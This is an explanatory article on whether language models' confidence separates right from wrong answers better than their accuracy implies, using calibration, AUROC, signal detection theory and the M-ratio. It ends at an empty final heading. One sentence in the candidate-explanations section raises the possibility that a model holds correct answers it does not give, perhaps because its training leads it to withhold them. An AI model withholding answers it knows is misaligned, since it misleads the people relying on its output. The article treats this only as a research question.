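# When a language model's confidence knows more than its answers

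## Answers, confidence and how each is read from a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer, and researchers can also obtain, in several ways, a measure of its confidence, which should be higher when the answer is right. Psychologists study the same two quantities in people as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A growing literature now applies the term to language models, without much agreement. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists some studies that report something like metacognition in models and others that conclude models are still far from it. A narrower puzzle in this literature is why some models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones better than the quality of their answers would suggest.

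Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 69 right. A researcher sorts the answers by the model's confidence and splits them into two halves of 50. In the higher-confidence half, 48 answers are right, compared with 21 in the lower-confidence half. The lower-confidence half therefore contains 29 of the 31 errors, which helps anyone deciding which answers to check.

It is also odd, because the confidence apparently carried information that could have produced eight more correct answers, but the model's answers did not benefit from it. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so the opposite of a wrong answer is right. Had the model given the opposite answer to every question in the low-confidence half, it would have scored 48 + 29 = 77. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. If one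 internal signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence, then confidence is by definition highest for the selected answer, and the system has no basis for concluding that it made a mistake.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Activations are hidden from a person using a chatbot, who sees only the finished text.

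Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token position draw information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. The activation at the last token of a question therefore cannot reflect an answer the model has yet to write, but the activation at the first token after the answer can reflect all of it.

After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can make more or less even. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next, so a four-token answer takes four runs. This procedure doesn't produce a measure of confidence in the answer as a whole, so researchers have to construct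 one.

### Four sources of confidence

The most direct source is the **answer log-probability**. The model gave some probability to each token of its answer, and researchers take the logarithm of each and average over the answer's L tokens:

(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given all the text before it)

For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the logarithms are −0.11 and −0.92 and their average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. Averaging keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they multiply more probabilities together. The average still mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although both are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore calls it a measure of fluency, though it does track correctness. In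 practice, companies that sell access to frontier models often do not expose these probabilities, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and the starting point for the subject. They let a model answer a question, then wrote a second prompt that contained the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The **probability of "True"**, or P(True), is the probability that the model gives to option (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, the models mostly gave values near 50%, which matched their real accuracy poorly. Adding worked examples fixed much of this, and on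 short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them. With the largest model, of 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, so Kadavath and colleagues infer that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

**Verbal confidence** is how sure the model says it is when asked, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain". It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any chatbot, but it is coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers. Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that token probabilities matched accuracy best and stated numbers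 matched it worst. Other studies have found the opposite, partly because of how they measured confidence.

The remaining source is a **linear probe**, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, records the activation at one layer and position for each, and marks each answer right or wrong. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum predicts whether the answer is right. For new questions, this sum serves as a confidence score. Training the probe does not change the model, but it requires an answer key. The other three sources use only the model's output, and this difference matters when interpreting the probe's score.

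Kadavath and colleagues built something similar, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. It worked well on trivia questions like those in its training set and less well on other tasks. They also noted that such a predictor might learn only how hard a question is in general, not what this particular model knows.

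### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two largely independent ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones. For example, two models might each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports 60% confidence every time. Model B reports 100% on each right answer and 99% on each wrong one. Model B's percentages come from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

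| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 100% | 99% | 0.40 | 1 |

Calibration error here means the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find its four errors. Model B is very overconfident about its wrong answers, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could find them all.

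AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. All 24 of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. In all 24 of Model B's pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves through all levels of confidence, and the area under it equals the share of pairs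 defined above.

The 100 yes-or-no questions give 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the researcher records only which half of the pile each answer fell in, the right answer is in the more confident half and the wrong one in the less confident half in 1,392 pairs. The reverse is true in 42 pairs, and both answers are in the same half in 705, for an AUROC of 0.82.

This count depends only on the order of the confidence values. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) concludes that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. Bad calibration is therefore often fairly easy to fix afterwards by rescaling the confidence values. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model looked badly miscalibrated after training on human feedback, but that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this. Rescaling cannot fix poor discrimination, because it cannot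 separate answers that received the same confidence. The puzzle of the 100 questions concerns discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

Real models fall between A and B. In the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. Its verbal confidence and answer log-probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, but their calibration errors differed more, at 0.13 and 0.20.

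Such figures depend heavily on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets, kept every answer fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Verbal confidence for the same answers scored 0.702, which is better than the first result and worse than the second. Anyone who claims that one signal contains more information than another therefore has to show that the measurement procedure didn't create the gap.

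An AUROC of 0.76 can't be judged high or low on its own. Servajean and Servajean argue that a system's skill at the task determines how much information is available for judging its answers, so a difference in AUROC between two models may result from a difference in skill. Psychologists correct for this in two-choice tasks with d', a measure of skill at the task, and the M-ratio, which compares the skill estimated from confidence with the skill estimated from the answers.

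### Changing activations to test what they do

A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct shows that the activations contain this information. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of these techniques, that a model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could read correctness from Gemma's activations even at token positions where altering the activation had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

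Experimenters therefore alter activations to see how the output changes. *Steering* adds a vector to an activation, such as one pointing from low-confidence cases towards high-confidence ones. If the model then states higher confidence, shifting activations in that direction can change its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines *patching* as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter copies in an activation from a run on the Eiffel Tower, and if the model now writes "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. *Ablation* sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to test whether the behaviour suffers. If it does, the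 model was relying on what the activation held. When the behaviour is unaffected, the information may have been irrelevant or the model may have had a second copy elsewhere, so a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

### Candidate explanations

Confidence could be better than the answers for several reasons, and more than one may apply at once. The measurement may be at fault, for example because a grading program marks correct answers as wrong or a formula does not suit the task. The answer and the confidence may come from partly separate internal signals, as second-order accounts of confidence hold; first-order accounts allow only one signal. The model may evaluate the answer after finishing it, when it has more text to work with than it had at the start. Or the confidence may track how hard a question is for any model, and carry little information about the model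 that is answering. These explanations have different implications for whether the model holds correct answers that it does not give, and whether its instructions or training lead it to withhold them.

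## The limit that accuracy sets on confidence in two-choice tasks

In the 100-question example, the model's accuracy was 69% and its AUROC was 0.82. Psychologists use signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions based on noisy evidence, to find the highest AUROC that 69% accuracy allows in a task with two possible answers. The theory applies to any decision-maker, human or machine, which the literature calls an observer.

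### Evidence, criterion and d'

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. The theory assumes that each question produces a single number x in the observer, the evidence for "yes". In a language model, x might be the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The value of x tends to be higher when the correct answer is "yes", but noise makes it vary from question to question, so the two groups have overlapping values.

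In the standard version of the theory, the values in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement. The distance between the centres of the curves is d'. If zero lies halfway between the centres, the "yes" curve is centred at d'/2 and the "no" curve at −d'/2. The observer answers "yes" when x is above a cut-off called the criterion, c, and "no" otherwise.

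A researcher usually cannot see x but can count answers. The hit rate H is the share of yes-questions that the observer answers with "yes". The false-alarm rate F is the share of no-questions that it also answers with "yes". Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formula that recovers d' from these two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, 69% of the curve lies below the point half a standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.69) is 0.5. An observer with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31 has a d' of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Another observer, more inclined to say "yes", might have rates of 0.84 and 0.50, which give a d' of 1 − 0 = 1. The two have equally good evidence, but the second is slightly less accurate (67% rather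 than 69%) because its criterion is too low.

A neutral criterion lies at zero, halfway between the curves. The observer gets a yes-question right unless noise pushes x more than d'/2 below the centre of the "yes" curve, and a no-question right unless noise pushes x more than d'/2 above the centre of the "no" curve. Accuracy is therefore Φ(d'/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A d' of 1 gives Φ(0.5), or 69%, and a d' of 2 gives Φ(1), or 84%.

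### Confidence from the same evidence

The standard model needs no further ingredient to produce confidence. As Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, set it out, the observer compares the same x with two more thresholds, one on each side of the criterion, and is confident if x lies beyond either. A value of x near the criterion could easily have come from either kind of question, while a value far from it probably came from one kind. With a neutral criterion, the probability that the answer is right is

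1 / (1 + e^(−d' × |x|))

where |x| is the distance from the criterion. If d' is 1, this probability is 50% at the criterion, 73% one standard deviation away and 88% at two. An ideal observer's confidence rises with this distance. It never falls below 50%, because, as Maniscalco and Lau point out, an observer should always choose the answer it considers more likely.

Since one number fixes both the answer and the confidence, d' also determines how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the questions that the observer answers with "yes", the right answers come from the part of the "yes" curve above the criterion, and the wrong ones from the part of the "no" curve above it. Both sets of distances follow from d', so we can calculate how often a right answer lies further from the criterion than a wrong one. That share is the ideal observer's AUROC.

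| d' | Accuracy | Best possible AUROC | Accuracy in the more confident half | Accuracy in the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 96% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 99.7% | 87% |

An observer with 69% accuracy and a neutral criterion therefore cannot exceed an AUROC of about 0.66 if its confidence comes only from the x it used to choose its answers. Noise in the confidence or a coarse rating scale can only lower the AUROC. If an observer with the same accuracy and criterion reaches 0.80, its confidence is as good as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 2, whose accuracy would be 84%.

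On the 100 questions, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the limit allows, and this can be seen without calculating an AUROC. An ideal observer with 69 right answers would have about 40 of them in its more confident half and 29 in its less confident half. The model had 48 and 21. Its less confident half was therefore 42% correct, whereas an ideal observer with a neutral criterion would fall below 50% only by chance.

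A biased criterion can raise the AUROC without any improvement in the evidence. An observer with a d' of 1 that answers "yes" to everything has an accuracy of 50%, but x is still higher on the yes-questions, which it gets right, than on the no-questions, which it gets wrong. If its confidence follows x, its AUROC is 0.76, well above the 0.66 in the table. An AUROC that looks too high for the accuracy can therefore be a sign of bias towards one answer, and a fair comparison has to take the criterion into account.

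### How meta-d' measures the surplus

Maniscalco and Lau solve this problem by measuring confidence on the same scale as the answers. Their measure, meta-d', is the d' that an ideal observer with the same bias would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the observer's actual d' gives the M-ratio. The observer with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has a d' of 1 and a meta-d' of about 2, so its M-ratio is about 2. Servajean and Servajean apply both definitions to AI models.

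To estimate meta-d', a researcher first sorts the trials into four groups by the correct answer ("yes" or "no") and the observer's answer. The researcher then counts how often the observer gave each confidence rating in each group, which makes sixteen counts on a four-point scale.

The next step is to guess a value of meta-d' and the positions of six confidence thresholds, three on each side of the criterion. These seven numbers predict how often each rating should occur. Among yes-questions answered "yes", for example, the predicted share of top ratings is the area of the "yes" curve beyond the highest threshold, divided by the area beyond the criterion. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of all the ratings gives the likelihood, which measures how well the guess fits the data. A computer then adjusts the seven numbers to maximize the likelihood.

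To keep the comparison fair, the procedure fixes the ratio of the criterion to d' at its value in the real answers, so it compares a biased observer with an equally biased ideal one. It also predicts ratings only within each of the four groups, so the fit does not use the number of right answers. Meta-d' therefore reflects the confidence ratings rather than the answers, which determine d'.

Maniscalco and Lau tried the procedure on ten million simulated trials. The simulated observer had a d' of 2, but the evidence behind its confidence contained extra noise, with a standard deviation of 1, that did not affect its answers. The fit gave a meta-d' of 1.07, for an M-ratio of 0.54.

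Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, explains how researchers usually read the ratio:

- At 1, confidence makes use of all the information that was available for the answer.
- Below 1, some of that information is missing from the confidence, as in the simulation.
- Above 1, confidence draws on something that the answer did not use. Fleming's examples are hunches, further processing of the stimulus, and knowledge of other influences on one's performance.

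These readings go beyond what the calculation shows. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory", because quite different mechanisms can produce the same value. A ratio above 1 could also result from careless answering, with no extra information in the confidence. If the criterion drifts at random from one question to the next, the observer gives some answers that its own evidence does not favour. This lowers d', while confidence may still follow the evidence closely. The standard model also assumes that both kinds of question produce equally variable evidence and that all questions are equally hard, and the limit changes if either assumption fails.

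The M-ratio also needs a lot of data. If the model in the 100-question example was equally accurate on yes- and no-questions, its d' is about 1 and the fit gives a meta-d' of about 3. (With finely graded confidence, a meta-d' of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. The example's AUROC is only 0.82 because many of its pairs are ties.) But this estimate depends heavily on the two errors in the more confident half. If two right answers in that half had swapped places with two errors from the other half, meta-d' would be about 2.4.

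Dividing by d' adds to the problem when d' is small, because a slight error in d' then changes the ratio a lot. For these reasons, Guggenmos (2021) generally kept only people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5 in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a study of a public database of confidence experiments. This reduced the sample from 6,912 people to 1,757.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the M-ratio. *metasignal* (Ranjan and Makwana, 2026) presents software that computes 17 measures from the same data. The measures come from *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), which found that three performed about as well as the M-ratio and none clearly outperformed it. The M-ratio is imperfect because it varies somewhat with a person's overall confidence, but the alternatives give no strong reason to abandon it.

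### Ratios in people

People usually fall short of the ideal observer. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024), for instance, volunteers' ratios in three versions of a visual task probably lay between 0.47 and 0.67. The control group in *Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task*, a study of patients on methadone, did better, with a mean ratio of 1.01 in a visual task and 0.85 in a memory task.

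Individuals can differ widely from the group average. Drescher, Van den Bussche and Desender (2018), in *Absence without leave or leave without absence*, showed 63 people two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which contained more. After each choice, participants rated their confidence by moving a cursor along a bar from "Sure false" to "Sure correct". The program made the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones, which kept everyone's accuracy close to 75%. As a result, d' hardly varied between people (mean 1.36, standard deviation 0.13). Meta-d' varied much more (mean 1.07, standard deviation 0.56). The ratio of meta-d' to d' averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and was above 1 for several participants.

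Some of those high ratios may be estimation error. Each person completed only 200 trials, half of Guggenmos's minimum, and estimation error will push some people's ratios above 1 even if nobody's true ratio is that high. The changing difficulty may also have raised the ratios. However, Drescher and colleagues found that people who answered faster tended to have higher ratios (a correlation of −0.39 between response time and ratio), a pattern that estimation error alone would be unlikely to produce. They suggest that fast responders commit to an answer while evidence is still arriving, and that the late evidence can then improve their confidence ratings but not their answers. They also acknowledge that motivated participants may have both answered faster and rated their confidence more carefully.

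### Blind insight

If d' is zero, the two bell curves coincide and x carries no information about the correct answer. Under the standard model, confidence then cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported that some people's confidence does separate them. The name reverses "blindsight", a condition in which patients with damage to the visual cortex can classify things they say they cannot see.

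The data came from eight artificial grammar experiments with a total of 450 student volunteers. Participants first memorised strings of five to nine letters, supposedly as a test of short-term memory. The experimenters then told them that the strings had followed a complex set of rules, and asked them to judge whether each of 60 or 64 new strings followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did. After each judgement, participants rated their confidence from 50, for a pure guess, to 100, for certainty.

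If researchers look for people who perform at chance by picking the lowest scorers, they will include some who know something and did badly by accident. Scott and colleagues therefore selected participants by their scores on early trials and analysed only their later ones. They first chose people whose d' was zero or below in the first half of the test, but this group scored above chance in the second half, with a d' of 0.20. They then based the selection on the first three quarters. This left 33 people, whose d' in the final quarter was −0.06, not significantly different from zero.

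In that final quarter, the 33 people's confidence still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Their mean meta-d' was 1.10, with a standard error of 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the 165 people who had performed above chance. An M-ratio would be meaningless here because it would divide by a number close to zero. The 33 people were right 50% of the time, the chance rate, when they reported some confidence, and 42% of the time when they said they were guessing. Their confidence was therefore informative only because their guesses were wrong more often than chance, as in the less confident half of the 100 questions, where accuracy was coincidentally also 42%.

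Scott and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations. One was that participants sometimes pressed the wrong key, noticed, and reported a guess. Accuracy on confident answers should then have been at least as far above 50% as accuracy on guesses was below it, but it wasn't. Another was that the evidence varied more for one kind of string than for the other. In simulations with a d' of zero and a generous difference in variability, only 1% of experiments produced an effect as large as the observed one.

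Scott and colleagues also simulated people with a true d' of 0.46 whose criterion drifted at random with a standard deviation of 1.5. The drift reduced the measured d' to 0.26 on average, but to zero in only 0.2% of the simulations. They conclude that confidence must either draw on information that did not go into the answer or use the same information in a substantially different way.

This conclusion would be important if the finding holds, because a standard single-signal model does not allow even a small effect of this kind. But the evidence is thin. A quarter of the test is only 15 or 16 strings, so the result rests on about 500 judgements by 33 people from one laboratory. The p-value for meta-d' was 0.015, but the researchers chose the three-quarter split after the half split had failed, so a chance finding is more likely than that figure implies. Nobody appears to have published a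 direct replication, successful or failed.

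## How question format and mixed difficulty change the limit

An observer with 69% accuracy has an AUROC limit of about 0.66 only if its evidence follows the two bell curves of the standard model. *How to measure metacognition* states that skill fixes the best possible relation between confidence and correctness only for a given spread of the evidence and a given bias. If the evidence is distributed differently, the limit changes, even when accuracy is still 69% and one internal signal still determines both the answer and the confidence.

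### An observer who knows or guesses

Suppose a model has the information to answer 38 of 100 yes-or-no questions and has none about the other 62. It gets the 38 right and guesses on the rest, getting 31 of them right, so its accuracy is 69%. If it is equally accurate when the correct answer is yes and when it is no, its d' is 1, the same as that of the standard observer with this accuracy.

The model is confident when it knows the answer and unsure when it guesses. As in the earlier example, there are 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 38 × 31 = 1,178 of them, the model knew the right answer and so gave it higher confidence than the wrong one. In the other 961 pairs, both answers are guesses, so they are ties and each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,178 + 480.5) / 2,139, or 0.775.

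This is well above 0.66, although the model does no further processing after it answers and conceals nothing. The standard observer has some doubt about every question, so it makes some errors with fairly high confidence. The know-or-guess observer does better because all its errors fall among 62 questions that it can identify.

A researcher using the standard model would wrongly conclude that the language model's confidence draws on information missing from its answers. An ideal observer with bell-curve evidence needs a d' of about 1.8 to reach an AUROC of 0.775, which suggests an M-ratio of about 1.8. Fitting meta-d' to the counts would not even give a finite estimate, because none of the language model's confident answers are wrong, so a higher meta-d' always fits the data better.

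*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes a thought experiment about vision that mixes two difficulties. On half the trials the image has no contrast, so the viewer guesses and is right 50% of the time. On the other half it has full contrast, and the viewer is always right. Overall accuracy is 75% and the AUROC is 0.83, above the limit of about 0.71 for bell-curve evidence at the same accuracy. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) concludes from this example that d' is "an incomplete measure" of how an observer reaches its answers, and that ratios which divide by d' should be interpreted cautiously.

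Dayan also simulated an observer that does have extra information. One part chooses the answer, with a d' of 1. Another part rates the choice, using a noisy copy of the same evidence and its own weak signal about the correct answer. This observer's M-ratio was 1.7, close to the 1.8 of the know-or-guess observer, which has no extra information. When Dayan made the separate signal ten times less noisy, the ratio rose to 4.5. A moderately high M-ratio may therefore mean that confidence uses extra information, or only that the observer knows some answers much better than others.

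### Two options, four options and free-form answers

At a given accuracy, an observer can exceed the AUROC of the know-or-guess observer only by doing worse than chance at some level of confidence. On a question with k options, a random guess is right with probability 1/k. If accuracy is at least 1/k at every level of confidence, the largest possible AUROC at an overall accuracy of a is

1/2 + (ka − 1) / (2a(k − 1))

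The two-option example, with its 31 wrong answers, shows why. If answers at every level of confidence are at least 50% accurate, each wrong answer can be paired with a different right answer at the same level. Confidence therefore cannot, on balance, separate those 31 right answers from the 31 wrong ones. Separation is greatest when the other 38 right answers all rank above these 62, as they do for the know-or-guess observer.

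With k options, one right answer can share its confidence level with up to k − 1 wrong ones. To reach an accuracy of a, a know-or-guess observer must know a share p = (ka − 1)/(k − 1) of the answers. A right answer drawn at random is known with probability p/a, in which case it has higher confidence than any wrong answer. Otherwise it ties with a wrong answer, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 1/2 + p/(2a), which is the formula above.

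| Accuracy | Limit with bell-curve evidence, two options | Limit with two options | Limit with four options | Limit with free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 69% | 0.66 | 0.775 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 84% | 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 93% | 0.90 | 0.962 | 0.987 | 1 |

The limit rises with the number of options because knowing that an answer is wrong becomes less useful for finding the right one. With two options, an observer who knows that an answer is wrong can give the other one, as the model in the 100-question example could have done. With four options, if an answer has a 10% chance of being right, the other three share the remaining 90%. Switching to one of them at random would raise the chance to 30%, but the observer would still be wrong most of the time.

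A free-form question has countless possible answers, so ruling one out hardly helps to find the right one. Someone who has to say who wrote an obscure novel may put down "John Smith", quite certain that this is wrong, because they have no better guess. Similarly, a model that can answer 69 questions out of 100 and makes up answers to the other 31 could have an accuracy of zero at its lowest level of confidence and an AUROC of 1 without having any unused knowledge of the right answers.

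Whether the original 100-question example is strange therefore depends on the question format. With two options, its AUROC of 0.82 is above the limit of 0.775 because the less confident half of its answers was only 42% correct, below the chance rate of 50%. This could still be luck, since 50 pure guesses produce 21 or fewer right answers about one time in six. With four options, 42% would be well above the chance rate of 25%, and 0.82 would be well below the limit of 0.925. For free-form questions, no AUROC is too high for the accuracy.

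These limits are generous, since few real observers divide questions so cleanly into known and unknown. A model with an AUROC below the limit may still use separate signals for its answer and its confidence, but the AUROC and accuracy alone are not enough to prove that it does.

### Questions of mixed difficulty

The know-or-guess observer is an extreme case of mixed difficulty, with a d' of zero on some questions and an infinite d' on the rest. Milder mixtures also raise the AUROC an observer can reach. Suppose d' is zero on half the questions and 2 on the other half, and confidence reflects both the kind of question and the evidence on it. Overall accuracy is then 67% and the AUROC is 0.74. An observer with the same accuracy on questions of uniform difficulty could reach at most 0.64.

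Rahnev and Fleming looked for this effect in data from an earlier experiment. On each trial, volunteers saw two brief displays of striped patches, judged which display contained a higher-contrast patch, and then rated their confidence on a six-point scale. A program kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy near 71%. Researchers often use this technique, called a staircase, to make people comparable, but it also mixes easier and harder trials.

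For each of 31 people, Rahnev and Fleming compared all 500 trials with only those at the person's most frequent contrast, an average of about 122 trials. The two sets had nearly the same d', but all five measures of metacognition were higher for the full set. AUROC was higher by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178. The difference was larger for people whose trials had varied more in contrast, and it remained when they drew equal numbers of trials from both sets. Rahnev and Fleming expect changes in alertness and gradual improvement with practice to have a similar effect, because these also make some trials harder than others.

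Miyoshi, Sakamoto and Nishida (2022), in *On the assumptions behind metacognitive measurements*, analyzed a much larger collection, 105 experimental conditions from a public database, and found no clear sign that mixing difficulties raised the ratio. But they point out that those experiments also differed in many other ways. Rahnev and Fleming's comparison is a better test of this question because it used trials from the same people in the same task.

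An increase of 0.18 could lift a ratio from 0.9 to just above 1, but it would not explain a ratio of 2. However, a staircase mostly presents trials of similar difficulty, while trivia questions may range from facts that nearly every model has learned to facts that few have. The inflation could be much larger with trivia questions, and researchers cannot fix it by adjusting contrast, as they could with visual stimuli.

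### Unequal spread and heavier tails

The standard model assumes that the evidence varies equally for yes-questions and no-questions, but this is often false when the task is to detect whether something is present. Suppose the evidence on no-questions is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence on yes-questions is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 2. A value of −3 is then about six times as likely to come from a yes-question as from a no-question, because the evidence on yes-questions is more spread out. An observer who treats −3 as strong evidence for "no" will be confident and usually wrong.

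Unequal spread can therefore change how well confidence separates right from wrong for one answer while barely affecting the other. In the simulations in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, unequal spread had little effect on the AUROC for "present" answers but a substantial effect for "absent" answers. In the paper's experiment, which compared two detection conditions with matched task performance, people's confidence in their "absent" answers was more informative in one condition than in the other, and the evidence did not have equal variance. A researcher who assumed equal variance could mistake such a difference for a difference in metacognition.

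The shape of the curves also matters, even if both have the same spread. Miyoshi and colleagues compared the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Extreme values are less decisive under the logistic curve, so an ideal observer's most confident answers include more errors. They simulated logistic observers whose confidence used all the evidence, so the true M-ratio was 1, and analysed the data with the standard bell-curve method. The estimated M-ratio was 0.76 at 69% accuracy and 0.84 at 89% accuracy, falsely indicating that information had been lost.

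The reverse error can produce a surplus, because the logistic method tends to give a higher ratio than the bell-curve method on the same data. When Miyoshi and colleagues applied both methods to human data, the average ratio was 0.95 with bell curves and 1.05 with logistic curves. In 399 of the 3,552 cases for which both methods worked, the bell-curve ratio was below 1 and the logistic ratio was above it. Neither method fitted the data clearly better, so we cannot tell from the data whether confidence contained more or less information than the answers in those cases.

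Ratios above 1 were also common, occurring in 37% of cases with bell curves and 45% with logistic curves. Estimation error must account for some of them, but Miyoshi and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating ratios below 1 as normal and ratios above 1 as exceptions that need a special cause.

### How far to trust the M-ratio

The M-ratio, which researchers often treat as a measure of metacognitive efficiency alone, can change even when only task performance or a person's thresholds for reporting high confidence change. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) found this by simulating plausible models of confidence. The ratio was free of these influences under only one model, in which confidence rests on a new sample of evidence that is independent of the sample behind the choice but always on the same side of the criterion.

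This matters because people's confidence does not seem to follow that model. Rausch, in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, fitted it and ten alternatives to data from 13 experiments. In every experiment at least one alternative fitted better, and Rausch calls the field's reliance on the ratio "misplaced". For three kinds of visual task, the best models combined evidence about the choice with separate evidence about how reliable the perception was. In a task where people judged numbers of dots, the evidence about the choice explained confidence on its own.

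According to *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements*, the standard algorithm for fitting meta-d' gives correct values only when meta-d' equals d', meaning that confidence neither loses nor gains information relative to the choice. If so, a meta-d'/d' ratio well above 1 may still show that the simple model is wrong, but it does not accurately measure how much extra information confidence carries.

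The M-ratio can be defended because it works tolerably well in practice. Guggenmos, in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that it still depends on task performance, but much less than the difference between meta-d' and d' does. Rahnev found a similar result in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* by comparing easy and hard versions of the same visual tasks in three large datasets. On average, meta-d' was about 2.5 standard deviations higher in the easy versions, while the M-ratio was only 0.18 standard deviations lower, so dividing by d' removed most of the dependence and slightly overcorrected.

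Comparing ratios between people or conditions is safer than comparing a ratio with 1. Miyoshi and colleagues' two methods often disagreed about whether a ratio was above or below 1, but they ranked individuals almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure that one group's confidence is more efficient than another's without knowing whether either group has excess sensitivity, which requires a ratio above 1.

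Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty and a task easy enough to give a d' above 1, and he cautions against assuming that a ratio above 1 means a gain of information. Miyoshi and colleagues add that a conclusion should hold under more than one assumption about the evidence. A ratio that stays well above 1 under these conditions is reasonable evidence that confidence reflected information the answers did not. Careless or inconsistent answering could still be the reason.

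### Free-form answers and information in bits

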